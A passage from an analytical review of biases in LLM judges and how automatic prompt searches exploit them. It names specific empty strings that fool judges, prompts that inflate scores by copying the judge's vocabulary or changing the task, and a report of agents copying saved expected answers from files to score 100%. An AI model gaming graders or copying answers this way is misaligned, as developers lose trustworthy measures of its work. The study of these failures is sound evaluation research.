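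One solution is to estimate quality separately. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses "gold" judgments as a stand-in for real quality and subtracts them from the judge's own scores. If a judge chooses its own answers 70% of the time and those answers win 60% of the gold judgments, the measured self-preference is 10 points, rather than the 20 points it would be if measured against an even split.

Subtracting the gold judgments still doesn't account for the difficulty of the question. A model that answers a question wrongly may also be unable to recognise the right answer. If it guesses between its own wrong answer and a correct one, it picks its own half the time, and the subtraction would count those picks as self-preference.

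Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, corrected for this with a second comparison. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference model's answer and recorded the probability that the judge chose its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference. Self-preference is the difference:

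Δ = P(judge chooses its own worse answer) − P(judge chooses another model's worse answer)

Both comparisons use the same question and reference answer, so guessing affects them about equally. Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods measured.

Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the 2024 news experiments. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4's probability of choosing its own worse summary was 47%, which was 23 points lower than its probability of choosing another model's worse summary. GPT-3.5 Turbo also showed no positive self-preference on either dataset. The large negative differences may mean that the replacement summaries were better than the judge's own. GPT-5 labeled both as worse than the reference, but they weren't necessarily equally bad.

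Some positive results remained after the correction. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points and Qwen2.5 72B by 19. These figures come from 58 and 50 questions respectively.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the judges' own wording from what was graded. Each of ten models, most of them from 2026, made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then graded all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one. Each model had characteristic preferences, and a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance.

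Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average grades. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but most of the other judges also rated its selections highly. Chae and colleagues then excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar grades, and adjusted for each judge's severity and the quality of each model's selections. This left a self-preference of 0.003 points. With all ten judges included, the same statistical model gave 0.18 points. A second statistical model, which let the effect vary by judge, showed no significant average preference but large differences between judges, so an average near zero doesn't show that any particular judge is unbiased.

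Labels had a clearer effect. The judge graded a selection 0.43 points higher when the instructions described it as the judge's own than when they attributed it to another language model. The true source made no measurable difference. On research proposals, the "own" label raised overall grades by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility grades by 0.12.

*Who judges the judges?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which LLM evaluators favoured job applications written by a model from their own family, with a reported self-preference bias of 67% to 82%.

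In most prompt searches, one model writes every output, so any fixed bonus the judge gives that model or its family cancels out when prompts are compared. The bonus would matter if the search also chose between task models, since the judge could favour its own family. Labels can also bias the judge if the program describes one output as the judge's own and the other as another model's, so developers should leave such labels out.

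A preference for familiar text would be harder to avoid. Chae and colleagues cite an earlier proposal that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text to which the judge model assigns a high probability. If this is right, prompts could score higher by producing wording close to the judge's own, even if another model writes the output. Chae and colleagues consider familiarity an unlikely cause in their experiment, but their judges saw only selections from a fixed list, so the experiment provides little evidence about familiar wording.

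### Empty answers that pass as correct

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found an extreme case when a reinforcement learning run with Qwen2.5 72B as the judge failed. The judge received the question, a reference answer and the trained model's answer, and decided whether the two answers matched. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and often consisted only of an opening phrase such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", but the judge still marked them as correct.

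Zhao and colleagues then submitted ten fixed responses to a range of judges. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None of the ten answers a question, so every positive verdict is a false positive. For each judge, the table gives the average false-positive rate over five benchmarks, the highest rate for any response on any benchmark, and the agreement with people on ordinary answers.

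| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | Not reported |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | Not reported |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM 32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 |
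| Master-RM 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5 72B's judgments closely matched people's on ordinary answers, but it accepted two thirds of the empty answers. The agreement test did not reveal this weakness.

Larger judges sometimes had higher false-positive rates. In the Qwen2.5 family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters had fairly low rates and good agreement, but the rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Having the judge reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average false-positive rate for Qwen2.5 72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5 7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

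Removing the question from the judge's input helped more on mathematics than on general reasoning. On a set of school mathematics problems, the share of empty responses that Qwen2.5 72B accepted fell from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions from the NaturalReasoning dataset, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Zhao and colleagues warn that a judge often needs the question to assess answers of this kind. The energy supplier could not use this method because its judge has to read the complaint to assess the summary.

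Zhao and colleagues offer retrained judges, the Master-RMs, as a fix. They started with 160,000 graded answers and added 20,000 examples that contained only the first sentence of a solution, all labelled as wrong. Multi-sub RM, an earlier judge with the same base model as Master-RM 7B, was trained on the original 160,000 answers alone, so the table shows how much each set of training data contributed. The original answers cut the average false-positive rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, and the extra examples cut it to 0.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the ordinary graded answers, although the extra examples also reduced the highest rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

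In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) later tested seven judges with 14 types of empty or misleading answer on 471 mathematics problems. The seven include Qwen2.5 7B and one other judge from the 2025 study, but not the Master-RMs. xVerify, a specialised judge, accepted each type on at most 0.4% of problems. R1-Distill-Verifier, another specialised judge, accepted a single opening brace on 63%, compared with 13% for the model it was trained from. R1-Distill-Verifier was still the more accurate of the two on ordinary answers.

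Qwen2.5 7B accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of problems in Lyu and colleagues' audit, but on no more than 24% in any of Zhao and colleagues' benchmarks. The studies used different problems, and their grading instructions may also have differed. A developer therefore has to test a judge with the instructions and tasks that the search will use.

Constant answers unrelated to the question have also scored highly on a benchmark graded by an LLM judge.

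A prompt search could exploit this weakness quickly, because the prompt "Reply only with 'Thought process:'" produces the same empty answer every time. A developer who read a few outputs would notice. A less obvious prompt might ask for a long plan before the summary, and the output limit could then cut off the summary. If the judge rewarded the plan, the developer could not detect the problem from the score.

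### Which biases have changed in newer judges

Some of these biases are weaker in newer judges. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8 27B hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places, and they were less biased overall than the typed decision models. In Lyu and colleagues' audit, the only judge from 2026, Qwen3.6 35B, accepted essentially only one of the 14 types of empty answer. Chae and colleagues' blind test found no self-preference on average once they controlled for quality and excluded the two judges that barely distinguished between selections.

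However, Lukassen and colleagues found that the same prompts caused errors in both LLM judges and typed decision models. Labels identifying the author still changed the grades that judges from 2026 gave, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

For other biases, the evidence comes from older models. Soumik ran the Markdown test in 2025. The nine CALM tests do not cover formatting or confident wording. Roytburg and colleagues measured self-preference mainly on models from 2024 or earlier. Qwen3.6 35B is a fairly small open model, so its result does not show how the largest commercial models of 2026 respond to empty answers.

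An optimiser can find new weaknesses in a judge, whereas fixed tests only cover known ones. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models as small as Llama 3.1 8B, trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict, learned patterns that also fooled GPT-4.1.

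## What happened when prompts were optimised against LLM judges

Finding out whether a search will exploit a judge's bias requires running the search and then measuring the winning prompt in another way. Four studies from 2026 did at least part of this, on contract review, instruction following, research reports and law exams.

### Copying the judge's vocabulary

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) is a field report on several months of automatic prompt optimisation in commercial use. Nine of its ten test suites contain contracts and compliance documents, and the tenth contains code. In a typical compliance case, an agent reads a contract clause, decides whether it breaks a policy, quotes the offending words and explains the problem. A program checks the decision and the quotation against a human reviewer's, and an LLM judge decides whether the explanation means the same as the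 reviewer's.

In one suite, the judge gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The search found a prompt that made the agent begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of these terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but Wahi reports that the agent identified defects no more precisely than before. The energy supplier's search might similarly find a prompt that starts every summary with "Customer impact and desired resolution:" because its judge scores those words highly.

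Some of the rise may have been correct. Wahi also describes a judge that failed a correct explanation for lacking an expected phrase. If this happened often in the same suite, the original pass rate of 23.1% was too low, and the preamble helped some good explanations pass. But it would help bad ones pass too, so the pass rate became a poor measure of the explanations.

The figures are also hard to check, because Wahi gives neither the number of cases nor any figures for precision. Of the numbers up to 100, only 65 could produce both percentages, and no suite has 65 cases, so the two percentages cannot come from the same number of cases in any suite. The judge may have graded more or fewer explanations after the change, which would mean the two rates are not fully comparable.

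Wahi recorded other judge errors that a search could exploit. One judge gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, while a human expert gave it 1 because the program never released the memory it used. Another judge failed an agent for reporting an illegal 36-month contract term instead of a stray semicolon in the same clause. A search using the first judge might favour prompts that produce conventional names, and one using the second might favour prompts that look for typing errors.

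### Faulty scoring code and wrong labels

Some of the worst results in the same report had little to do with the judge's ratings. In an early prototype, Wahi optimised the instructions of a judge that rates code from 1 to 5. The score was the mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's ratings and the reference ratings, so lower was better. One rewrite replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any ratings, and the scoring program silently entered a 3 for each missing one. The error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the program selected this prompt as the best.

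The mean absolute error penalises a constant offset, even though the offset does not affect the ranking, and rewards guesses near the middle of the scale. Suppose five programs deserve ratings of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 2. A judge that rates each of them one point too high ranks them perfectly but has an error of 1. Rating every program 3 gives an error of only 0.6, although it does not rank them at all.

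Wahi states that only a human audit caught the broken prompt. Yet the paper counts the incident among 13 changes that automatic checks rejected or reversed, so the total may overstate what the checks caught.

Incorrect labels caused another failure. A program labelled clauses by searching reviewers' feedback for a particular piece of text. If the text was missing, the program labelled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer had described a violation. One agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses but was labelled compliant. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge relied on the label and counted the report as a mistake. The search then deleted the tax rules from the prompt. A more capable judge that relied on the same label would have caused the same deletion.

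Scoring code can also reject good prompts. One rewritten prompt asked the agent for a list of findings, but the scoring script expected a different format and crashed, which could give correct answers a score of zero. A separate scoring rule accepted the agent's quotation only if at least half of the words found in either its quotation or the reviewer's appeared in both. If the reviewer quoted a 50-word passage and the agent quoted only the 20 words that mattered, the agent would score about 0.4 and fail. A prompt search could raise this score by selecting prompts that ask for whole paragraphs.

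In some early runs, the agents could open files and found saved results that contained the expected answers. They copied them and scored 47 out of 47 on a contract suite, but scored 68.1% without file access and the saved results. On five other suites, agents that copied the answers scored 100%, compared with between 35.3% and 88.9% without them. The first suite exposed the problem because the agents passed a faulty case that required them to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. Agents can copy answers without any prompt search, but copying would make a search useless because every prompt would score 100%.

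Optimisation appeared to work in at least one run. On a suite of 100 cases, it raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this the only result in the paper that supports a claim of generalisation. But the held-out gain is only two cases, and because an LLM judge scored both sets, the gains could still include judge bias.

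All of this comes from one author's account of internal systems that other researchers cannot inspect. The models belong to one family, each pass rate comes from a single run, and no control runs show what would have happened with a different scorer. The incidents show that such failures can occur, but Wahi warns against using them to estimate how often.

### Prompts that pass by changing the task

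In the PrefPO study, Singhal and colleagues use the term "prompt hacking" for cases where a prompt satisfies accurate checks in a way the user would not want. They started with IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. They kept the 148 prompts that GPT-4o failed at least once in 20 attempts, and optimised each separately for 15 rounds with PrefPO and with TextGrad. An LLM's feedback guided the rewriting, and the programmatic checks determined which prompt was finally chosen.

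One original prompt asked for at least 50 sentences, and TextGrad changed this to exactly 65. Other rewrites cut a 300-word limit to 200 words or banned words that the user never mentioned. These changes make the output more likely to pass, but they restrict it in ways the user did not request. It is not always clear when a stricter limit goes too far. Models count words badly, so aiming for 280 words may be a sensible precaution when the limit is 300.

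GPT-4.1 classified each prompt three times for prompt hacking, and the majority result was used. PrefPO-Minimal is a version of PrefPO that instructs the rewriting model to change the prompt as little as possible.

| Prompts | Share with suspected hacking | Average length relative to the original | Share that passed all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.8% | 1 | Not reported |
| TextGrad | 85.8% | 14.7 | 84.5% |
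| PrefPO | 37.2% | 4.7 | 82.4% |
| PrefPO-Minimal | 31% | 2.2 | 75.7% |

An original prompt cannot be a hack of itself, so the 12.8% are false alarms. If GPT-4.1 raised false alarms equally often for the rewritten prompts and missed no real hacks, the true shares of hacked prompts would be about 84% for TextGrad and 28% for PrefPO. But long lists of detailed requirements may cause more false alarms, and TextGrad's prompts were by far the longest. GPT-4.1's three votes were unanimous for 83% to 91% of the optimised prompts, so it was consistent, but it could still have been wrong. No people checked its verdicts on hacking.

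Sixteen employees of Distyl AI, the company that developed PrefPO, rated the prompts for ten tasks on readability, specification and ease of maintenance, without knowing which method had produced them. PrefPO's prompts averaged 3.53 out of 6 and TextGrad's 2.60. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.17, so the raters agreed little about individual prompts. The difference in averages supports the claim that PrefPO's prompts are better written, but it does not validate the hacking figures.

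TextGrad's extra hacking brought little benefit. TextGrad passed all 20 runs on 125 of the 148 tasks and PrefPO on 122, a difference well within the margin of error. PrefPO-Minimal passed all 20 on only 112, so some of the rewriting it avoided may have helped.

Luck may have raised all these pass rates. A prompt that succeeds 95% of the time has a 36% chance of passing 20 runs in a row. If runs are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one of five such prompts will do so. The reported rates overstate the prompts' reliability if they come from the same runs used to pick the winners.

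Singhal and colleagues also tested PrefPO on nine reasoning tasks with known answers, so the results show whether an LLM's preferences lead to more correct answers. GPT-4o averaged 71.3% with a plain prompt. PrefPO raised this to 83.9% when GPT-5 compared outputs without seeing the correct answers, and to 87.5% when it saw them. On a task about ambiguous pronouns, the corresponding figures were 54.8%, 67.7% and 81.8%. Giving GPT-5 more examples of this task did not help when it couldn't see the answers, probably because it could not tell which outputs were better.

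These gains are real improvements in accuracy, but GPT-5's preferences may not account for all of them. One of the two starting prompts already told the model to think step by step, and a validation set with known answers determined the final choice of prompt.

### Why prompts grow

The lengths in the table are averages over all the prompts each method produced, including those that were not selected. Individual prompts vary widely in length. The standard deviation for TextGrad is 10.75 times the original length, so some of its prompts grew far more than the average.

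In one example, the user wanted a poem about two people meeting in a coffee shop, with a fixed closing sentence. TextGrad's prompt had 4,002 characters, PrefPO's had 350 and PrefPO-Minimal's had 302. TextGrad's prompt banned contractions and accented letters, and it told the model to check the character code of the final question mark. All three prompts passed the checks in every run, so the results did not favour the shorter ones.

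A rewriting model usually responds to a failure by adding an instruction, and a score that ignores prompt length doesn't reward removing old ones. TextGrad rewrites the same prompt repeatedly, while PrefPO rewrites the loser of each comparison, which may have been rewritten only a few times before. Singhal and colleagues suggest this is one reason changes build up more slowly in PrefPO. Comparing the two averages therefore partly means comparing prompts that were rewritten different numbers of times.

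Prompts also grew in the GEPA experiment by Lumer and colleagues. Their research agent has two prompts, one for planning and writing the report and one for searching. Their combined length grew from 1,069 to 3,611 words in the winning version. Two later versions had more than 4,000 words and scored 0.03 and 0.07 lower on the validation set. Lumer and colleagues take this as evidence that the extra text did harm. With only 24 validation tasks, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

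### How much of a gain survives on new tasks

Lumer and colleagues designed their experiment to measure transfer, the part of a gain that remains on new tasks or under a different judge. They split the tasks by source article, so no topic appeared in more than one of the training, validation and held-out sets. GEPA ran the agent 240 times and produced six new versions of the agent's prompts.

| Tasks | Starting prompts | Winning prompts | Gain |
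|---|---|---|---|
| 24 validation tasks | 0.672 | 0.874 | 0.202 |
| 500 held-out tasks | 0.702 | 0.781 | 0.079 |
| Change from validation to held-out | +0.030 | −0.093 | −0.123 |

The 95% confidence interval for the held-out gain is 0.051 to 0.107, so the score clearly improved. But a developer who reported only the validation result would have overstated the gain by a factor of about 2.6.

The winner's score fell by 0.093, as the winner's curse predicts for a prompt chosen partly by luck. The other 0.030 of the gap comes from the starting prompts, which scored higher on the held-out tasks. The winner's curse does not apply to them because GEPA did not select them for their scores. The validation tasks may have been slightly harder, or the starting prompts may have had unlucky runs. With 24 tasks, the standard error of their average is about 0.06, so a difference of 0.030 could be due to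 chance.

Lumer and colleagues also rescored both versions and reported the parts of the reward separately. On the validation tasks, the starting prompts produced 21 correct answers out of 24 and the winning prompts produced 24. A wrong answer sets the whole reward to zero, so these three tasks had a large effect. Multiplying the share of correct answers by the average citation score gives a rough estimate of each part's contribution:

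| Source of the gain | 24 validation tasks | 200 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| More correct answers | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Better citations | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The totals differ slightly from 0.202 and 0.079 because they come from new runs and, in the held-out column, from fewer tasks. By this estimate, nearly all of the improvement in citations carried over to new topics, but most of the improvement in correct answers did not. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to selection on a small sample with a noisy judge. The check for correct answers mostly uses fixed rules and uses an LLM only for near misses, so the small sample probably mattered more than the judge's noise.

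Three runs of the whole search with different random seeds produced validation gains of 0.202, 0.290 and 0.147, and held-out gains of 0.079, 0.130 and 0.112. Every held-out gain was clearly positive, but smaller than the validation gain by 0.034 to 0.160. The run with the smallest validation gain had the second-largest held-out gain, so a developer could not have relied on validation scores to rank the runs correctly.

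### Memorised answers that earned nothing

Answers to the training questions took up 52% of the winning planning prompt and 39% of the winning search prompt. One answer gave the number of languages that a particular model supports.

The memorised answers cannot easily explain the high validation score, because the validation tasks covered different topics from the training tasks. Lumer and colleagues also tested the winning prompts on the 24 training questions, where the memorised answers should have helped most. The winning prompts scored only 0.090 higher than the starting prompts, and the share of correct answers was 0.92 for both. Some of the memorised answers did not match the reference answers.

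With so few questions, the standard error of the 0.090 gain is probably about 0.07, so a moderate benefit can't be ruled out from this test alone. The unchanged share of correct answers is stronger evidence against a benefit, although only about two answers were wrong with the starting prompts. On 96 new questions about the training topics, the gain was smaller for topics with memorised answers (0.071) than for the others (0.154), whereas useful memorisation would have produced the reverse.

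Lumer and colleagues then removed the memorised answers from the winning prompts and tested the shortened prompts on 100 held-out tasks. The starting prompts scored 0.684, the shortened prompts 0.731 and the full winning prompts 0.767. The researchers conclude that most of the gain came from general rules, such as giving the answer first and supporting each claim with its own citation. The scores are consistent with that conclusion but do not establish it, because neither increase is clearly different from zero.

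### One number or itemised feedback

In another experiment, Lumer and colleagues varied the scoring and feedback during the search. The usual feedback covers each part of the reward separately, noting, for example, that a link does not exist or that a source does not support a claim. They compared this with three variants, ran two searches for each, and rescored all the prompts on the same 120 held-out tasks.

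| Scoring and feedback during the search | Validation gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|
| Itemised feedback | +0.118 | +0.075 |
| Itemised feedback, with only three reward levels | +0.150 | +0.079 |
| Itemised feedback, with every output scored three times | +0.109 | +0.059 |
| A single number | +0.040 | −0.021 |

Lumer and colleagues call itemised feedback the causal ingredient behind transfer. The comparison supports its importance, but the negative result for single-number feedback depends on one prompt. GEPA accepted no new prompt in one of the two single-number searches, so that search's gain should be zero, and the other must have lost about 0.042 to produce the average. With 120 tasks, the standard error is about 0.03, so the true effect of that prompt could be zero.

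A more cautious reading is that the rewriting model found no useful change in two attempts when it was given only a number. For the energy supplier, feedback such as "the refund amount is missing" would probably guide rewriting better than a score of 6 out of 10. It would also give the search more detailed information about what raises the judge's scores.

Scoring each output three times did not increase the held-out gain. This again suggests that the judge's random errors were not the main problem, but two searches per variant are too few to be sure.

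### Whether the research agent's judges were right

The judges that guided the search also graded the held-out tasks, so any bias in their grades could have raised the held-out score too. One author graded a small sample of citations without seeing the judges' verdicts, and the published comparisons use 45 verdicts for each question. The judge and the author agreed on whether a source was relevant 77.8% of the time. Because most sources were relevant, about 71% agreement would be expected by chance, and kappa was 0.23. In all ten disagreements, the judge was stricter than the author.

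Agreement on whether a source supported the claim was 80.0%, with a kappa of 0.60. The judge tended to be too generous, and in seven of the nine disagreements it accepted a source that only covered a related topic. A search could exploit this by favouring sources that look right but do not contain the stated fact.

Some evidence suggests that judge bias does not explain the whole gain. Fixed rules determine 40% of the citation score, and the share of links that worked rose from 0.827 to 0.913 on held-out tasks. Report length did not change in a small test of six queries per version, so length bias is an unlikely explanation. Claude Opus 4.8, from a different provider than the original judges, also scored the winning prompts higher. Its scores showed a gain of 0.129 on 12 held-out tasks, compared with 0.069 from the original judges on the same tasks. But 12 tasks are too few to measure the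 size of the gain or to rule out a bias that both sets of judges share.

### Whether a gain survives under a different judge

Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between judges more thoroughly in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*. They used LEXam, a set of open questions from Swiss law exams in English and German. The original prompt resembles advice to a law student. They optimised it for four models with ProTeGi, which rewrites prompts in response to written criticism.

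Each search used 60 questions to generate criticism and 240 to choose between prompts. One set of searches used scores from Qwen3-32B, a relatively lenient judge, and another used scores from DeepSeek-V3, a stricter one. Both judges had the same grading instructions. Elganayni and colleagues then had both judges score the winning prompts on 2,541 held-out questions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model that answered | Strict judge: original prompt | Strict judge: tuned to strict | Strict judge: tuned to lenient | Lenient judge: original prompt | Lenient judge: tuned to strict | Lenient judge: tuned to lenient |
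|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 46.3 | 49.7 | 53.4 | 51.9 | 54.2 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 | 58.6 | 59.3 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 65.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.9 | 67.6 | 66.8 | 64.2 | 67.4 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 63.0 | 68.8 | 69.7 |

All the optimised prompts beat the original under both judges. Elganayni and colleagues emphasise that prompts tuned to the lenient judge gained more under the strict judge than prompts tuned to the strict judge gained under the lenient one. For gpt-oss-20b, the gains were 7.2 and 2.3 points respectively. However, these gains are on different scales, and a point from the strict judge may not represent the same improvement as a point from the lenient one.

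Comparing prompts under the same judge avoids this problem. The strict judge gave higher scores to the prompts tuned to the lenient judge for three of the four models, and their average advantage across all four was 2.4 points. The lenient judge scored them higher for every model, by an average of 2.7 points. The lenient judge's generous scoring therefore does not fully explain the advantage.

The content of the prompts may explain this. The strict judge's criticism led to prohibitions, such as one against adding anything the question did not mention, and to narrow rules about particular laws. One prompt contained a tax rule for general partnerships, which is irrelevant to most legal questions. The lenient judge's criticism was more often about missing content and led to general plans, such as identifying the type of question before choosing a structure. Elganayni and colleagues conclude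 that developers should optimise with lenient judges.

The experiment does not show that leniency itself made the difference, because its only two judges also differ in size, training and the kind of criticism they write. It ran one search for each combination of model and judge, so the published standard errors of about half a point do not cover variation between searches. When Lumer and colleagues repeated a search in their experiment, the held-out gain changed by up to 0.05, or 5 points on this scale. Seven of the eight comparisons favour the prompts tuned to the lenient judge, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the eight come from only four pairs of prompts.

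It is also unclear whether the better-scoring answers are better legal answers. A high score from the second judge rules out tricks that work on only one judge, but both may share a preference, such as one for longer answers with more headings. Elganayni and colleagues reviewed the ten questions with the largest gains and found the new answers more detailed and legally plausible. All the improved answers were also longer. Longer answers may earn exam marks by covering more of the expected points, so length alone does not make the gain false. But the ten largest gains are unlikely to be typical, and no independent lawyers graded a random sample.

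The original prompt told the model to answer in the language of the question, but the winning prompt tuned to the lenient judge for gpt-oss-20b tells it to write in German. This change apparently did not lower the scores, since Elganayni and colleagues report that optimisation improved them on both German and English questions. Either the model often ignored the instruction, or the judges gave high scores to German answers that might have been less satisfying to students who had asked in English.

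### Telling the causes apart

Noise, memorisation, judge bias and faulty scoring code can all make a prompt look better than it is. Testing the prompt on new tasks can reveal the first two, but judge bias and coding errors can still inflate the new scores. Suppose the energy supplier's winning prompt gains 20 points on the validation set but only 8 on new complaints. Noise or memorisation may explain the 12-point difference. The remaining 8 points can still include judge bias and scoring errors, because both tests used the same judge and code.

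| Cause | Best evidence | Does the false gain disappear on new tasks with the same scorer? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The gap in the research-agent experiment | Yes, on average |
| Memorisation | Training answers in the research agent's prompts, with no measured benefit | Yes, if the topics are new too |
| Judge bias | The preamble of standard terms in Wahi's report | No |
| Faulty scoring code or labels | The placeholder rubric and the deleted tax rules in Wahi's report | Not if the same fault affects the new tasks |

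Prompt hacking does not fit neatly into any of these categories. When a TextGrad prompt required exactly 65 sentences, the checks correctly found at least 50. They did not measure the freedom the user had lost, and neither would new tasks with the same checks.

The four studies' strongest evidence is for noise, because Lumer and colleagues used 500 held-out tasks and repeated the search. The evidence for judge bias is weaker because Wahi's example is clear but hard to verify, and the legal experiment could contain a large shared bias or none. None of the studies had independent people grade a random sample of outputs from before and after the search, which would have measured the bias directly.

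## Whether better, stricter or multiple judges solve the problem

A developer who finds that a search has exploited its judge may try to repair the judge. Length-controlled scoring and retraining against empty phrases each address one known weakness. Other repairs are meant to improve the judge overall through clearer instructions, written reasoning, a more capable model, a stricter passing mark or several judges instead of one.

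### Rewriting the rubric

Wahi tried over six rounds to improve the judge that rates code from 1 to 5, comparing its ratings with reference ratings for 54 repositories. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages and average errors.

| Round | Change to the judge | Exact matches out of 54 | Total error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 36 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions to counter leniency | 24 | 37 |
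| 3 | Maximum scores for backend code that leaks memory | 25 | 37 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 35 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for a similar fault in frontend code | 23 | 39 |
| 6 | Reasons written before the score | 28 | 31 |

Four rounds of changes to the instructions never raised the number of exact matches above the original 25. In round six, Wahi left the rubric alone and changed only the order of the output. Each word a language model writes depends on the ones before it, so the score can depend on the reasons only if the reasons come first. Reasons written after the score may simply justify it.

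Wahi considers this the most effective change, but the gain is small. Round six matched five more repositories than round five, the worst of the six, and only three more than the original rubric. Even if five repositories changed from wrong to right and none changed back, a sign test would give p = 0.06. The total error also fell, from 36 points at the start to 31.

The reference ratings are another weakness. Senior engineers rated 15 of the repositories. Wahi then tuned a model until its ratings were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, and used it to rate the other 39. Most of the comparison therefore measures agreement with another model, although the paper sometimes calls the references expert human labels.

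The final prompt matched 80% of the ratings on a 15-repository tuning set but 51.9% on all 54 repositories. If the tuning set was the 15 repositories that engineers rated, the prompt matched 12 of those ratings and 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Wahi attributes the gap to overfitting. But the ratings for the other 39 came from a different source, so overfitting may explain only part of the gap.

Counting exact matches may also miss some useful changes. Capping the score for one kind of fault can correct the scores of only the repositories with that fault, which may be few. Similarly, the energy supplier could cap the grade of any summary containing an invented cause. This might barely change the judge's overall agreement with staff, yet stop a search from adopting prompts that produce such summaries.

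Other errors are harder to correct with instructions. One code library in Wahi's tests contained passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 and praised the error handling as defensive. Its assessment covered the relevant code but was wrong, so an instruction to look more carefully might not have helped.

Developers can also automatically rewrite the judge's prompt. In *When Gradients Collide*, Darshan and Divekar (2026) tried this for judges that grade several criteria, using written criticism to guide the changes. In six of ten configurations, the search never improved on the initial prompt. When the criticism covered several criteria at once, its specificity fell from 9.0 to 3.7 on their measure. Combining the instructions for separate criteria into one prompt also lowered the judge's rank correlation by 5.3%. The supplier may therefore do better with separate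 prompts for accuracy and completeness, though this requires more model calls.

### Instructions meant to reduce bias

Soumik compared ways of reducing judge bias on 400 MT-Bench comparisons with human verdicts. The basic prompt asked for a verdict and reasoning. The study gives the alternatives short codes:

- S1 runs the basic prompt in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts differ.
- S4 adds scores for five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness.
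- S5 requires a step-by-step analysis before the verdict.
- S8 combines the analysis and the five criteria in one prompt and runs it in both orders.

The table shows agreement with people for the basic prompt and three of the alternatives. The last column gives the result of the padding test described earlier, where a positive number means the judge preferred longer answers.

| Judge | Basic | S1 | S5 | S8 | Length preference, basic to S8 |
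|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 65.5% | +0.40 to +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 65.2% | 69.5% | −0.12 to +0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 65.7% | −0.04 to +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | +0.44 to +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 71.0% | +0.24 to +0.36 |

The largest gain was 11.5 points, for Claude with S8. S8 corrected 69 of Claude's verdicts but made 23 correct ones wrong. Adding only the five criteria (S4) changed agreement by −1.0 to +2.2 points, so a longer rubric had little effect here too.

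Testing four alternatives to the basic prompt on five judges gives 20 comparisons, and about one of these would appear significant at the usual 5% level even if none of the alternatives worked. After correction for this, only the S8 gains for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash remain significant in a direct test of the paired verdicts. A regression in the same study also finds a significant gain for Claude with S5. The sample was too small to reliably detect gains of less than about 4 points, so the other judges may have improved slightly.

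Some of the improvement is in how the judges handle ties. People called 97 of the 400 comparisons ties. Flash called 17 ties with the basic prompt and 65 with S8, so better recognition of ties could account for its entire gain. Recognizing ties better would make a prompt search less noisy, but it wouldn't necessarily make the judge better at choosing between unequal outputs. Claude instead went from 98 ties to 50, which suggests that S8 helped it choose between answers it had previously called equal.

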